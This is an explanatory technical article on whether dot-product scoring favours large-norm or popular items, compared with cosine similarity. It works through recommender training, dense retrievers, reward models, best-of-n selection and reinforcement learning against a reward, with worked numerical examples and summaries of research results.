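# Does dot-product scoring favour frequent or large-norm responses in reward and retrieval models?

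## How dot product and cosine score a response

The dot product turns two lists of numbers into one number. Machine-learning systems use it to measure how well two things match, such as a viewer and a video or a search query and a document. If you picture each list as an arrow, the dot product is large when the arrows point the same way, and it grows when either arrow gets longer. Cosine similarity, the usual alternative, depends only on direction. Builders of recommender systems, which pick videos or products for people, know that the dot product can favour popular items because their arrows often end up long. It is much less settled whether the same bias affects systems that score text, such as search models and the reward models used to train chatbots.

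### Vectors, norms and angles

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an object, arranged so that similar objects have similar lists. *Embeddings*, a page in Google's machine-learning course, places borscht, salad, pizza, hot dog and shawarma on a line from least to most like a sandwich, which gives each dish an embedding of one number. Apple strudel fits badly on that line because it is a dessert, so the course adds a second axis for "dessertness" and places strudel at (0.5, 0.3) and hot dog at (0.2, −0.5). It then adds a third axis, liquidness, to account for borscht. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Training sets their values, and a single coordinate rarely has a nameable meaning.

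Such a list is also a vector, an arrow from the origin to a point in space. The norm of a vector v, written ‖v‖, is the arrow's Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Strudel has norm √(0.25 + 0.09), about 0.58, and hot dog has norm about 0.54.

To take the dot product of two vectors q and d, multiply their matching coordinates and add the results. For strudel and hot dog that gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.05. Geometry gives the same number by another route:

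q·d = ‖q‖ ‖d‖ cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the vectors. Its cosine is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine score is the dot product divided by both norms, cos θ = q·d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖). For strudel and hot dog it is −0.16, an angle of about 99 degrees, so on these two axes their vectors are nearly at right angles and point slightly away from each other.

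Cosine scales both vectors to norm 1 before taking their dot product. When every vector already has norm 1, dot product and cosine give the same score, so the choice between them matters only where norms differ. Google's *Measuring similarity from embeddings* shows that straight-line distance also gives the same ranking for norm-1 vectors, since the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2 cos θ.

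### Three responses, two rankings

Suppose a system ranks three candidate responses to a prompt. It scores each one against a target vector, which represents what the system is meant to select for and here has norm 1.

| Response | Norm | Cosine score | Dot-product score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Cosine ranks A first and C last. The dot product swaps them, although every vector has the same direction in both columns.

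The reversal is easier to understand with coordinates. Let the target be (1, 0), A be (0.80, 0.60), B be (0.84, 0.86) and C be (1.00, 1.73). The dot product with the target is then the first coordinate, so C scores highest. C's large second coordinate lowers its cosine score but doesn't affect its dot product. Which treatment is right depends on what the coordinates represent. A response with a large norm may contain more of the desired quality, so the reversal alone does not prove that the dot product is wrong.

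C overtakes A because its norm is twice A's (2.0 to 1.0), while A's cosine is only 1.6 times C's (0.80 to 0.50). With a norm of 1.5, C would have had a dot product of 0.75 and come last under both rules.

The target's norm does not affect the order of the scores. If it were 2, the dot-product scores would be 1.60, 1.68 and 2.00, which is the same order as before. Feng and Watanabe (2026) state the general result for search in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*: the norm of a fixed query multiplies every score equally, so only the documents' norms can change the ranking.

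### Retrievers, reward models and preference embeddings

A retriever is the part of a search system that picks the texts most relevant to a query from a large collection. In 1975, Gerard Salton and colleagues introduced the vector space model, which represented each document by weighted counts of its words and, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), ranked documents by their cosine with the query. A dense retriever also compares vectors, but a neural network produces them. *Agentic Large Language Models* says dense retrieval uses the same cosine operation and gives dense passage retrieval as an example, but Feng and Watanabe list that system among those that use the plain dot product. Other systems fix every norm at 1, including the retriever defined in *Directional Posterior Feedback Fusion for Query Reformulation in Dense Retrieval* (2026) and the embeddings that OpenAI sells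 through its API. Retrievers can also select responses. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a model that encodes an incoming email as a vector and searches for the possible replies whose stored vectors have the highest dot product with it.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which is supposed to be higher for responses that people like better. Developers use it as a stand-in for human judgement in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure that adjusts a language model towards answers people prefer. The standard way to build one, according to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from an existing language model. That model reads the prompt and response and produces a vector at every token (a word or piece of a word). The vector from the last layer at the last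 token, the final hidden state h, serves as a summary of the whole text. A small linear layer then converts h into the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still gives this as the typical design. In the notation of Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, the last step is

r = w·h + b

where w is a learned vector, the reward head, and b is a constant. So an ordinary reward model ends in a dot product, and the same w scores every response to every prompt. In the models that Nadaf examines, a normalisation layer rescales the hidden state before the head acts on it, which limits how far the norm of h can vary. A reward model can also do without a head. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compare the standard design with implicit reward models, which compute the reward from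 the probability that a language model assigns to the response. The three-response example does not carry over directly to those.

Reward models are trained on pairs of responses in which a person chose one and rejected the other. To learn from these pairs, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item i a positive strength p_i and sets the probability that i beats j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a reward turns this into σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and training lowers its average over the data. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the constant b cancels. In the example above, dot-product rewards put C ahead of A by 0.20, which gives a 55% chance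 that a person prefers C. Cosine rewards put A ahead by 0.30, which gives a 57% chance that the person prefers A. If the person chose A, the dot-product loss would be 0.80, compared with 0.60 if they had chosen C, and training would raise A's reward relative to C's.

A single number per response cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead give each response a vector, called a preference embedding. To compare two responses, their model rotates the first vector by 90 degrees within each pair of coordinates and takes its dot product with the second. The result is the log-odds that a person prefers the first response. Three vectors of norm 1 spaced evenly around a circle then form such a cycle, where each beats one neighbour with a score of 0.87, about a 70% chance, and loses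 to the other by the same amount. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every response has the vector (r, c) with the same constant c. Rotation preserves norms, so large vectors could produce large scores here too, but Zhang and colleagues scale every embedding to norm 1 to keep training stable. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a model that learns a vector for each person and computes the reward that person would give a response as the dot product of their vector with the response's features.

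### Four kinds of target

These systems may score a response against four kinds of target vector: a query, a reward head, a person's preference vector, or the average vector of a policy's responses. The targets differ mainly in how much they vary. A retriever has a new query vector for every search, whereas a reward head stays fixed after training. A person's vector lies between the two because it is constant for each user but differs between users. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a compromise in which all users share a small set of reward directions, but each user has their own weights. The weighted sum of the directions is that user's target.

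One can sample a policy (here, the language model that generates the responses) many times on the same prompt, embed the samples and compare each with their average. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) does this to choose an answer. It scales each answer's embedding to norm 1, finds a centre, and treats an answer near the centre as representative. This is a form of best-of-n, which means drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest score. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) instead penalise a response for resembling the others. Their training reward rises with the response's dot product with a reference answer, which plays the role of a query in search, and falls with its average dot product with the policy's other samples.

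### The claim from recommender systems

The best-known version of the claim that the dot product favours frequent items comes from Google's teaching material. According to *Candidate generation overview*, part of Google's course on recommendation, items that occur very often in the training data, such as popular YouTube videos, "tend to have embeddings with large norms". For items at an acute angle to the query, a larger norm means a higher dot product and a better chance of recommendation. Google advises designers who want popularity to count to prefer the dot product, but to watch that popular items do not take over. As a compromise, it suggests raising the norms to a power α between 0 and 1 before multiplying. With α = 0.5, the three responses in the example score 0.80, 0.77 and 0.71, which restores the cosine order. Google's clustering lesson repeats the claim almost word for word, calling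 the norm "length". Both pages present it as a tendency and cite no measurements.

The claim that dot-product scoring favours frequent responses assumes that training gives frequent items larger vectors and that the score scales with vector norm. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. A rare item may get few updates in training and so keep a large initial norm, in which case, Google warns, the system may recommend rare items over more relevant ones. Norm still affects the score in this case, but the rare items have the larger norms. OpenAI's embeddings all have norm 1, so differences in norm cannot affect their scores. Even then, a frequent item could score well because its vector lies at a small angle to most targets, so high scores for frequent items are not enough to show that norms are responsible.

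"Frequency" also means different things for videos and for text. For a recommender, it is the number of times an item occurs in the training interactions, such as views or purchases. In work on language, it usually means how common a word is. For a policy, it can mean how often the model produces a given response, or a close paraphrase of it, when sampled repeatedly on one prompt. Google's claim uses the first sense, which applies poorly to reward models because they store no vector for each response and instead compute one from the text, including texts that never occurred in training. Lambert adds that developers most commonly train reward models for a single pass over the data. Most responses therefore have little opportunity to become frequent in the way a YouTube video does, though the words in them recur thousands of times.

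The three senses of "frequent" can coincide. "Thanks!" is a frequent reply in any collection of emails, it consists of a very common word, and a language model asked for a short reply would probably produce it often. If a scoring model ranked it highly, the ranking alone would not show which kind of frequency was responsible, or whether the reply was simply a good one.

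## When a larger norm raises a score and when it only spreads scores

Doubling the norm of a response's vector without changing its direction doubles its dot product with the target. A score of 0.3 becomes 0.6, which moves the response up the ranking, while a score of −0.3 becomes −0.6, which moves it down. Large vectors therefore have an advantage only if scores are positive on average or whoever uses the scores looks only at the top of the ranking.

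### Ranking against a fixed target

When the target is fixed, its norm doesn't affect the ranking, so responses rank by ‖d‖ cos θ. Feng and Watanabe prove this in a proposition about four scoring rules, which remove the query's norm, the document's norm, both or neither. Removing only the query's norm gives the same ranking as the dot product, and removing only the document's norm gives the same ranking as cosine.

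The proposition covers one target at a time. If a search engine showed every document that scored above 0.5, queries with larger norms would return more documents, because the same cut-off would apply to every query.

In a reward model with r = w·h + b, increasing the norm of h without changing its direction raises the reward if w·h is positive and lowers it if w·h is negative. For example, if w·h = 2 and b = −3, a larger norm would raise the reward even though the reward is −1.

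### The average score at a given norm

Take all the responses whose norm is m. Their average score is ‖q‖ times m times their average cosine. If norm and angle are independent, the average cosine is the same number c at every norm, and

average score at norm m = ‖q‖ m c

Dot-product scoring favours large-norm responses on average only if the mean cosine c between response and target is positive. With a target of norm 1 and c = 0.2, responses of norm 1 average 0.2 and responses of norm 1.5 average 0.3. With c = −0.2 the averages are −0.2 and −0.3, so the larger-norm responses score lower, and with c = 0 both averages are zero. The standard deviation of the scores grows in proportion to the response norm m, whatever the sign of c.

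Even a small mean cosine can matter, because its effect depends on how much cosines vary. The cosines between randomly oriented vectors in D dimensions and a fixed target have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√D. In 300 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.058, so a mean cosine of 0.06 is about one standard deviation above zero. If scores are roughly normal, a response of norm 1.5 would then outscore one of norm 1 in about 61% of pairs, compared with 50% when the mean cosine is zero.

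The mean cosine is positive when the targets have a shared direction and the items tend to point that way, which can happen in recommender training. A reward model has only one target, the reward head, so its mean cosine depends on whether hidden states tend to point towards that head.

Independence between norm and cosine is a strong assumption. If the average cosine of responses with norm 1.5 were two thirds that of responses with norm 1, both groups would have the same average score. Feng and Watanabe find that document norms sometimes vary with relevance, so we can't assume independence in a real retriever without checking.

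### Keeping the best of n

When the mean cosine is zero, a larger norm gives no advantage on average. If two responses have norms of 1.5 and 1 and normally distributed scores, each scores higher half the time. But the larger-norm response scores higher 63% of the time when both scores are positive, and only 37% when both are negative. Best-of-n selection is almost entirely between responses with positive scores, so it favours larger norms.

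Suppose that scores are normally distributed with mean 0, and that their standard deviation is 1 for 90% of responses and 1.5 for the 10% with larger norms. In a best-of-10 with nine ordinary responses and one large-norm response, the large-norm response wins 18% of the time. To calculate this, write its score as 1.5z, where z is a standard normal draw. The other nine all score lower with probability Φ(1.5z)⁹, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x, and we average this over z. With 900 ordinary responses and 100 large-norm ones, a large-norm response wins 77% of the time, which is the average of Φ(1.5z)⁹⁰⁰ when z is the largest of 100 standard normal draws.

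| Responses drawn | Ordinary | Large-norm | Large-norm group supplies the best | Large-norm group supplies the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 42% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 77% | 77% |

Large-norm responses make up 10% of the responses in every row. Their share of the winners grows because a difference in spread matters more at more extreme scores. A large-norm response is 1.6 times as likely as an ordinary one to score above 1, but 17 times as likely to score above 3. The best score among 900 ordinary responses averages about 3.2, compared with about 3.8 among 100 large-norm ones.

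The last column follows from symmetry, since reversing every sign turns the best response into the worst. Large vectors are concentrated at both ends of the ranking here. If the mean cosine were positive, they would appear more often at the top than at the bottom.

Search engines and recommenders make the same kind of selection from far larger pools. *Understanding and Improving Proximity Graph based Maximum Inner Product Search* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2019) examines the ten highest dot products for each of 1,000 queries in four collections of between 137,000 and 5 million vectors. The 5% of items with the largest norms filled between 87.5% and 100% of those places. Their share was 89.5% in the Yahoo!Music collection, even though the norm at the 95th percentile was only 1.16 times the median. A vector with that norm advantage has the higher score in just 55% of pairs in which both scores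 are positive (Liu and colleagues report 56%), so they argue that the number of competing items amplifies a small advantage. To check this, they took random samples of another collection, which kept the distribution of norms the same, and found that large-norm items filled more of the top ten in larger samples.

Pool size probably explains only part of the result. If 5% of the Yahoo!Music items had norm 1.16, the rest had norm 1, and scores were normal with mean zero, the large-norm items would take about 30% of the top ten. The actual share of 89.5% suggests that the mean cosine was also positive or that the scores were far from normal.

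### When the wider group has a lower average

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this contest for correct and incorrect answers. If both groups have normal scores, the group with the larger spread supplies the winner with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, even if its mean is lower. They estimate the n at which the wider group catches up as

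n* = exp(Δ² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²))

where Δ is the narrower group's lead in mean score and σ₁ and σ₂ are the two spreads. For spreads of 1 and 1.5, a lead of 1 gives n* of about 7 and a lead of 2 gives about 3,000. The formula ignores the sizes of the groups, so a minority group would catch up later than this.

When the mean cosine is negative, large-norm vectors therefore need a larger n to gain an advantage in best-of-n, but they still gain it if some of them have positive cosines. The normal model becomes inaccurate as n grows, because cosines cannot exceed 1. This caps the score at ‖q‖ ‖d‖, a limit that also rises with ‖d‖.

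Unequal spreads occur in real reward models. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had larger variance. Under the theory, best-of-n should then improve and later get worse as n grows. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed this pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by n = 512.

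Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) found in *Whether or Where?* that such failures are rare. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than the average response in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on programming problems. The smaller pools may explain part of the disagreement, because 32 responses barely reach the scores at which spread dominates. The three papers show that unequal spread can decide which response best-of-n selects, but none of them measured norms, so the spread could come from angles or from ordinary scoring errors.

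Gui and colleagues also prove a result they call "scale beats shift". If a score equals true quality plus normal noise, and the noise has the largest spread at one level of quality, best-of-n converges on responses of that quality as n grows. If that level is below average, the result is worse than choosing at random. In one simulation, the score put 83% of pairs in the right order, but the quality of the responses best-of-n selected still eventually declined. Developers usually grade reward models by their accuracy on pairs, but high accuracy does not rule out poor quality among the top-scoring responses.

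### Reinforcement learning against a score

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, usually by maximising the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ). The exact solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βs), where s is the response's score and β is larger when the penalty is weaker, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses this solution as a simplified model of training.

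Multiplying each response's probability by e^(β × score) and renormalising favours groups with widely spread scores, for much the same reason as best-of-n does. At β = 2, before renormalising, a score of 1.5 multiplies a response's probability by 20, while a score of −1.5 multiplies it by 0.05. The average of those two factors is about 10, so the gains far outweigh the losses. For normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average factor is e^(β²σ²/2). In the running example, the large-norm group starts with 10% of the probability and ends with 17% at β = 1, 58% at β = 2 and 97% at β = 3.

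*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) cites proofs that best-of-n comes close to this solution for large n when rewards are bounded. But best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so doubling the norm of the reward head does not change which response it selects. In reinforcement learning, doubling the head's norm has the same effect as doubling β, unless the developer rescales the rewards first.

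The spread of scores also limits how much reward training can gain and how quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that if rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy within a KL divergence of K from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K) in average reward. Raising σ from 1 to 1.5 therefore raises that limit by half. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves an upper bound on the training gradient that gets smaller as the variance of the reward falls. The policy therefore learns very little from a prompt whose responses all score about the same, even if the reward model ranks them correctly.

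Outputs that are rare before training can become common after it if the scoring model overrates them. Dandapanthula and colleagues consider a policy that rarely produces bad outputs and a scoring model that mistakenly rates them above good ones. If the bad outputs start at 1% and score one point too high, they make up half of what the trained policy produces at β = 4.6. A check of 100 samples before training would find one bad output on average. If large norms were rare and came with inflated scores, a similar check could miss them too.

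### Terms that both responses share

Some of a vector's norm has no effect on which response wins. Suppose that two responses to the same prompt have vectors c + u₁ and c + u₂, where c is a part they share, perhaps because it represents the prompt. The difference between their scores is

w·(c + u₁) − w·(c + u₂) = w·(u₁ − u₂)

The shared term w·c, like the constant b, cancels in the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, however large c is. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss on such pairs therefore doesn't penalise a large shared term. The term also doesn't affect best-of-n, because it adds the same amount to all n scores, or the reinforcement-learning solution, because it multiplies every probability for that prompt by the same factor before normalisation.

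When the vectors share a component c and differ only in u, their norms and angles are not independent. If u has no average tendency towards the target, the norm it adds spreads the scores around w·c without raising their average. The mean cosine may still be positive because of c. A positive mean cosine is therefore evidence of an advantage for large norms only if the larger vectors also have a larger component towards the target.

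The shared vector c does not cancel in cosine scores, because adding it changes the norms by which cosine divides. Take responses A and C from the earlier three-response example, with vectors (0.80, 0.60) and (1.00, 1.73) and target (1, 0). Their cosines are 0.80 and 0.50. Adding the shared vector (0, 5) to both leaves C ahead by 0.20 on the dot product, as before, but the cosines become 0.141 for A and 0.147 for C. This reverses the cosine ranking, although the difference between the two vectors is unchanged.

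## Why frequent items acquire larger norms in recommender training

Matrix factorisation, the simplest kind of modern recommender, stores one vector for each user and one for each item and scores a pair by their dot product. The vectors start as small random numbers, and training moves them slightly for every interaction in the data, so a popular item's vector moves more often. Whether these movements add up to a large norm depends on the loss, which items serve as counterexamples, and how strongly training pulls vectors towards zero.

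### How each interaction moves an item

Interaction data show what people chose but rarely what they rejected, so training has to supply the rejected items itself. Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), a standard loss for this purpose, takes a user u, an item i that the user interacted with, and a "negative" item j drawn at random from the rest. Its loss is −log σ(u·v_i − u·v_j), which is the Bradley-Terry loss with dot products as the rewards. One training step changes the chosen item's vector to

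v_i + ηg u

where η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong order. The same step changes v_j to v_j − ηg u. An interaction thus pulls the chosen item towards the user and pushes the negative item away by the same amount.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Unbalanced Interactions*, add up these steps over all of training. More popular items get more pulls, but if training draws negatives uniformly, every item gets about the same number of pushes. Suppose the average item has 100 interactions and training draws one negative for each interaction. Every item then gets about 100 pushes, so an item with 2,000 interactions has a surplus of about 1,900 pulls, while an item with 5 has a surplus of about 95 pushes. The rare item moves in the opposite direction, but its surplus cannot exceed about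 100. In the MovieLens-10M film ratings, Ren and colleagues found that the total change in a popular film's vector pointed almost exactly along its accumulated pulls, while the vectors of unpopular films had moved mostly along their accumulated pushes.

A surplus of pulls produces a large norm only if the pulls agree in direction. A thousand unit vectors in random directions have a sum of norm about 32, but if each has a component of 0.2 along one shared direction, those components add up to 200. In *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that the pulls on popular items do agree. The average of the users who chose a very popular item is close to the average of all users, so popular items all move in the same direction. A niche item has few users, and their average points in a direction particular to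 that item.

The argument holds only if the average user vector is not zero. Liu, Yin and colleagues assume it starts nonzero by chance, since a finite set of random vectors never cancels exactly. Training then enlarges it, because each step also moves the user by ηg(v_i − v_j), and most interactions involve popular items, so most users move towards those items. Users and popular items therefore come to share a direction, which makes their mean cosine positive, and this is the condition for large norms to raise scores on average.

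The growth slows as the model learns, because g shrinks. In one dimension, with η = 0.1, u = 1 and the competing item's score held at zero, 100 pulls raise an item's score from 0 to 2.2, and 10,000 pulls raise it to 6.9. A hundred times the interactions gives about three times the score, so under this loss norms should grow more like the logarithm of popularity than in proportion to it.

### What regularisation does to rare items

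Most recommenders also penalise large vectors, to stop them from fitting accidents in the data. The effect is easiest to calculate in ridge regression with one unknown number v. Suppose v has to fit n observations y_1, …, y_n that average to the true value a. Ridge regression minimises Σ(y_k − v)² + λv², and the solution is

v = a n / (n + λ)

With λ = 10, an item seen twice keeps 17% of its true value, an item seen 20 times keeps 67%, and one seen 200 times keeps 95%. Two equally liked items can therefore end up with values that differ by a factor of almost six. Unlike the difference caused by accumulated pulls, this one remains however long training runs, because it is part of the solution that training converges to. Shrinking the values of rarely seen items is also reasonable, since two good reviews are weak evidence that an item is good.

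The shrinkage depends on how the penalty scales. If each observation added its own penalty, the total penalty would be λnv² and every item would keep the same fraction, 1/(1 + λ). *Theoretically Sound Item Similarity Measures for Recommender Systems* (2026) makes a related point about models that store a weight for each pair of items, where the best weight is the number of users who chose both items divided by the penalty. Setting the penalty to √(n_i n_j), where n_i and n_j are the two items' interaction counts, makes the weight equal to the cosine between the items' interaction columns, which still tends to be larger for popular items. For example, among 10,000 users, two unrelated items with 100 users each share one user on average and have a cosine of 0.01, while two with 1,000 users each share 100 and have a cosine of 0.1.

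Loveland, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Weight Decay in Collaborative Filtering*, tested how much the scaling matters in practice. Weight decay, the usual form of the penalty, multiplies each vector by a number slightly below 1 at every step. Each step trains on a small batch of interactions, but common software applies the decay to the whole table of vectors, so an unpopular item's vector shrinks at every step and rarely gets an update from the data to compensate. On four datasets (MovieLens-1M, Gowalla, Yelp2018 and AmazonBook), item norms correlated strongly with popularity under moderate decay, both with BPR and with DirectAU, a loss that uses only angles. Without decay, the correlation was weak for both losses. It was also weak for DirectAU when decay applied only to the items in the current batch, which is equivalent to a penalty per observation.

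The weak correlation between frequency and norm under BPR without decay counts against the simplest accumulation explanation, in which pulls alone are enough to give frequent items larger norms. Random initial norms may have hidden the effect, or training may have stopped before it became large. The experiments do not show which.

Stronger weight decay improved the ranking of popular items at the expense of unpopular ones, but turning it off often reduced overall accuracy. Loveland and colleagues then removed weight decay and gave each item an initial norm that rose with the logarithm of its popularity. With plain matrix factorisation, accuracy differed from the tuned models' by an average of 0.12%. Weight decay had evidently helped mainly by encoding popularity in the norms.

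### Why norms grow under a cosine loss

Training with DirectAU changes vector norms even though its loss does not depend on them. Scaling a vector leaves the loss unchanged, and only turning it can reduce the loss, so the gradient is at right angles to the vector. A finite step at right angles makes the vector slightly longer. By Pythagoras, the new squared norm is the old one plus the squared size of the step.

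Loveland and colleagues combine this growth with weight decay. For a loss equal to minus the cosine, the expected change in an item's squared norm in one step is approximately

P η² sin²θ / ‖v‖² − 2ηλ‖v‖²

where P is the probability that the item appears in the batch, θ is its angle to the user, and λ is the strength of the decay. Popularity enters only through P. If training continued until the two terms balanced, the norm would be proportional to the fourth root of P, so an item that appeared in 100 times as many batches would have about 3.2 times the norm, at the same angle.

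Without decay the first term remains, and it still rises with popularity. Atamaniuk (2026), in *Orthogonal Norm Growth in Two-Tower Retrieval*, studied this case on MovieLens 32M and on Amazon Books, which has 1.2 million items. With a larger learning rate, the correlation between an item's frequency and its norm was 0.66 on MovieLens and 0.63 on Amazon. With a smaller one it was almost zero, although every step was still at right angles to the item's vector. This is plausible because, starting from norm 1, a thousand such steps of size 0.1 give a norm of 3.3, while a thousand of size 0.01 give only 1.05, an increase that differences in the initial norms could easily hide. The same effect may also explain why Loveland and colleagues saw so little correlation without decay.

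Atamaniuk then ranked the same trained items twice, once by dot product and once after scaling every item to norm 1. In the models trained with the larger learning rate, the most frequent 1% of items filled 72% of the top 100 places on MovieLens under the dot product and 29% after scaling. On Amazon, the shares were 60% and 6%. With the smaller learning rate, the shares were about 1% in both rankings, roughly what random recommendations would give, so those models may not have learned much.

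A more realistic model added a vector computed from each item's description to the item's own stored vector. Its correlations between item frequency and norm were 0.47 and 0.40. Atamaniuk retrained it while cancelling the immediate norm growth from each update to the stored vector, and the correlations fell to 0.20 and 0.15. Two standard measures of accuracy under dot-product ranking also fell, by 17% to 22%, so the extra norm of popular items carried useful information on ordinary test data.

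*Closing the Long-Short View Gap in Sequential Recommendation without Cached History* shows a similar pattern in shopping data from Taobao.

The 2026 paper compares two versions of the same model. The version trained with dot-product scores had item norms between 0.8 and 1.5, with no consistent relation to popularity. In the version trained on angles, norms fell smoothly from 2.5 or more for the most popular items to about 1.2 for an isolated group of rare ones. These norms don't affect the ranking while the system ranks by angle, but they would favour popular items if a developer later switched to the dot product.

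### Popularity in the direction of the vector

Cosine scoring removes only part of the effect of popularity, because the training updates that enlarge a popular item's vector also turn it towards a shared direction, that of the average user. Suppose a popular item and a rare item each have an individual part of norm 1, at right angles to the shared direction. Along the shared direction, the popular item has a component of 2 and the rare one 0.5. A target of norm 1 pointing along the shared direction gives them dot-product scores of 2 and 0.5, and cosine scores of 0.89 and 0.45. Normalising therefore reduces the popular item's advantage from a factor of four to a factor of two but leaves the order unchanged.

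Liu, Yin and colleagues measure the shared direction, which they call the popularity direction, by subtracting the average vector of the least popular items from that of the most popular (the top 5%, for example) and scaling the result to norm 1. In LightGCN, a model that blends each vector with those of its neighbours in the graph of interactions, an item's component along this direction had a correlation of 0.99 with its popularity on MovieLens-1M. That component is the item's norm multiplied by the cosine of its angle to the popularity direction, so the correlation does not show how much of the popularity is reflected in the norm and how much in the angle.

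Their correction changes the user vectors and leaves the item vectors, including their norms, unchanged. For each user, it learns two numbers, which set how far to shift the user vector along the popularity direction and along a personal direction. The personal direction is the average of the items in the user's history that the model already scores highest (the top 30% in the main experiments). During this fine-tuning, the popularity shift applies only to the scores of negative items in the loss, and the personal shift only to the scores of chosen items. The final user vector includes both shifts.

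Liu, Yin and colleagues applied the correction to five models on Amazon-Book, Yelp and Tmall, datasets with 2.1 to 3.9 million interactions. Accuracy, measured by mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the first correct item appears nearer the top of the list, rose in every case, by 6% to 29%. With both matrix factorisation and LightGCN, the correction also beat seven earlier methods for reducing popularity bias on all three datasets. On Tmall, the average popularity of the top ten recommendations fell by 21% to 47%, though no item's norm had changed.

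However, the popularity shift contributes little to the accuracy gains. For matrix factorisation on Tmall, the correction raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.0599 to 0.0677. The score was still 0.0672 without the popularity shift in the final user vectors, but fell to 0.0591, slightly below the uncorrected score, without the personal shift. Liu, Yin and colleagues also stress that the training loss fell to less than 5% of its earlier value, but a shift towards items from the user's own training history would lower that loss in any case.

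*Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) provides more direct evidence about angles. It divides items into four groups by popularity. On the Coat dataset, the average cosine between users and the items they had chosen rose from the least popular group to the most popular. The model had trained on these pairs, so part of the rise may only mean that it fits popular items better.

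The number of dimensions also affects how much a dot-product model favours popular items. In one dimension, a model can produce only two rankings, one the reverse of the other. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of “Low” Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, prove that with n items and d dimensions, a model can produce at most n^(2d) different complete rankings, so a model with few dimensions is limited in how well it can reflect individual taste. They also show that if a user vector ranks a set of popular items above a set of rare ones, it must also rank every item vector in a cone around the popular items above those rare ones. In their experiments on film, music and product data, models with few dimensions recommended items that were much more popular than those recommended by models with more dimensions. On MovieLens-20M, popularity bias was smallest at 512 dimensions, while accuracy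 kept improving up to 1,024. These results concern the whole dot product and do not separate the effect of norm from that of angle.

### What normalising the items achieved

In the best-known test of removing item norms, *Test-Time Embedding Normalization for Popularity Bias Mitigation* (2023), Kim, Park and Kim trained LightGCN as usual and divided each item vector by its norm only when making recommendations. Their general formula multiplies the cosine by ‖v‖^(1−p), which is the compromise in Google's course with α = 1 − p. The main results use p = 1, which gives plain cosine. They trained one set of models with BPR and the other with sampled softmax, a loss that trains the model to pick the chosen item out of a group of negatives. Recall@20 is the share of a user's held-out items that appear in the top 20.

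| Dataset and loss | Correlation of norm with popularity | Recall@20, dot product | Recall@20, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, BPR | 0.62 | 0.044 | 0.081 |
| Gowalla, sampled softmax | 0.47 | 0.075 | 0.142 |
| Yelp2018, BPR | 0.69 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| Yelp2018, sampled softmax | 0.73 | 0.009 | 0.049 |
| MovieLens-10M, BPR | 0.71 | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| MovieLens-10M, sampled softmax | 0.84 | 0.011 | 0.065 |

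Normalising raised recall in all six cases, but Kim and colleagues used test sets in which every item was equally likely to appear, which favours normalising. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting*, explain that test sets are balanced this way because a random sample of interactions contains mostly popular items and so favours a biased model. A balanced test set is biased the other way, and results on it reveal little about accuracy on ordinary traffic. Even on the balanced Gowalla set, normalising improved recall for the four less popular fifths of the items but not for the most popular fifth.

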